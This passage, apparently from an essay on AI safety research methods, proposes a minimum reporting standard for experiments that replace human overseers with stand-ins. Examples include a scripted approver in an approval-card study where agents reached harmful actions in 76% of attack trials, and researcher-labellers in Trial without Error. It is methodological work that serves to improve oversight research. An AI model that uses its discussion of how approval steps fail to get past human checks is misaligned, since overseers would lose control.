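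DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers the first small studies of AI decision support with real clinicians. Its reporting items include the users' training, errors by the system or its users, and the cases in which users departed from the AI's recommendation, with their reasons. This last item is also useful when researchers compare a simulated overseer with real ones, because the cases in which they decided differently are more informative than an overall rate of agreement.

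### A minimum report

The following list is a synthesis of these guidelines and of the problems in the experiments described earlier. No standards body has adopted it. For each stand-in, a paper should report:

1. which component the experiment replaced and what took its place, with the full script or prompt and the version of any model;
2. what the stand-in knew or could do that the real component could not, and the reverse;
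3. its error rate for each kind of error, its delay, and its workload compared with the workload expected in use;
4. who operated it or wrote its rules, and whether that person knew the hypothesis;
5. the main result at several error rates, including the rate at which the conclusion would change;
6. any comparison with the real component;
7. the claim, in words that mention the stand-in.

Where researchers did not measure something, they should write "not measured" instead of leaving the item out.

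Reporting results at several error rates can take very little work. For the approval card, the only figure needed is the share of attack trials in which the agent reached the harmful action, which was 76%. If users deny a share d of these actions, at most 0.76 × (1 − d) of attacks succeed. That limit is 0% for the scripted approver, about 8% for a user who denies nine in ten, and 66% for a user who denies 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands. The last figure is an illustration, because the testers did not see these cards, but reporting all three would keep readers from mistaking the zero for a prediction.

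Comparing a stand-in with the real component can reveal errors that describing the stand-in would not. Lebrun and colleagues also ran their cookie experiment online, with photographs in place of the robot and the man. Online, 53% of people said they would accept a plain cookie from the robot and 26% from the man. On campus, 61% accepted one from the robot and 65% from the man. The online version reproduced people's suspicion of the extra $2, but it also showed a strong preference for the robot that did not appear in person. The photographs may not be the only cause of this difference, since the online participants were Americans of all ages and most of those on campus were students.

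The table below gives the minimum report for *Trial without Error*, in which two researchers oversaw game-playing agents until a classifier took over the oversight.

| Item | Entry for *Trial without Error* |
|---|---|
| Component and replacement | Two of the paper's four authors took the place of a hired human overseer |
| Extra knowledge and abilities | They had helped define the catastrophes, knew what the labels were for, and could review old episodes |
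| Errors, delay and workload | Some Road Runner labels were wrong, and relabelling a sample would give a rate; 0.8 seconds per decision in Pong, in a slowed-down game; about 4.5 hours of watching, with a catastrophic action about every two minutes in Pong |
| Operator | The researchers themselves, who knew the hypothesis |
| Range of error rates | No planned range; correcting the Road Runner labels cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame |
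| Comparison with the real component | None with hired overseers |
| Claim | With labels from attentive experts, a classifier can take over the blocking of simple catastrophes that are avoidable at the last moment; it succeeded fully in two games and partly in a third |

The biggest gap is the range of error rates, and researchers could fill it without any more human oversight. They could flip 1%, 5% and 10% of the recorded labels at random, retrain the classifier each time and count the catastrophes. Since real overseers' mistakes may not be random, they could also run a test with every example of one kind of danger labelled harmless.

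### Cost and box-ticking

People who have to follow reporting rules often object to them. According to NASA (2010), five of the agency's ten centres did not agree to the proposed standard when asked in 2008. NASA adopted it that year anyway and has since revised it twice. The 2026 handbook limits paperwork by letting engineers cite existing evidence instead of writing new documents.

Much of the minimum report takes just as little work. Researchers already know who wrote their script and what information it had access to, and can report both in two sentences. Measuring a real overseer's error rate can require many paid participants, which a small research group may not be able to afford. In that case, the group can report the error rate as "not measured".

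A more serious objection is that authors will fill in the form without changing what they do. The evidence from medicine is mixed. In 2012, Turner and colleagues reviewed CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, for the medical research network Cochrane. Journals that endorsed the guideline reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals that endorse guidelines may also have stricter editors.

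Hair and colleagues avoided that problem with a randomised experiment, published in 2019. They split animal research papers submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* into two groups, and authors in one group had to complete a checklist for the ARRIVE reporting guidelines. No published paper in either group complied fully with the guidelines. Reporting clearly improved on only one item, the animals' living conditions. Requiring a checklist therefore achieves little if nobody checks the paper against it.

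Reporting in robotics was still poor a decade after Riek's proposal. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) examined 325 studies from 2020 to 2022 and found gaps in the reporting of basic facts such as the children's ages and session length. Bagchi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 121 relevant studies but could use only 26. These findings don't show what reporting would have been like without Riek's guidelines, and they aren't specific to Wizard of Oz studies. Repeating Riek's original count on recent papers would be a better test.

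The cookie experiment shows that willing authors do use such guidelines, but also that disclosing a weakness does not remove it. The wizard's knowledge of the hypotheses remained a weakness even after the paper disclosed it. Similarly, according to NASA's 2010 presentation, the agency's own grades measure how rigorous the work was, not whether the result is credible. Reviewers of an AI safety paper would have to use the completed form to question the claim, rather than treat the form as a mark of quality.

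### Asking more of stronger claims

Strict requirements could also slow down early research, when a team may only want to know whether an idea works at all. V&V 40 suggests an answer, which is to let the requirements rise with the strength of the claim and the consequences of acting on it. Steinfeld and colleagues drew a similar line in robotics between rigorous models of people and simple placeholders. For an approval step, the requirements might look like this:

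| Claim | What the paper must provide |
|---|---|
| The software stops an action when the approver denies it | A description of the stand-in and what it knew |
| One approval screen is better than another | Also results at several error rates, with the point at which the order reverses |
| The approval step will stop 90% of attacks in use | Also a comparison with real users under a realistic workload |
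| Companies can safely give the agent access to customers' accounts | Also tests in actual use, and a review by people who did not build the system |

A team with a new idea could then publish quickly at the first level. The scheme also removes an incentive to hide a stand-in, because a script is adequate evidence for the first claim.

It has a loophole, since authors can make a modest claim in the limitations section and a much stronger one elsewhere. Irshad and colleagues did this when they compared their card to automatic emergency braking. Reviewers should therefore hold a paper to the strongest claim it makes anywhere, including in its abstract.

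Later papers can also leave out the conditions when they cite a result. NASA addresses this by keeping its warning labels attached to the number. For the approval card, the label could be as short as "0% of attacks succeeded with a scripted approver that denied every high-risk request".
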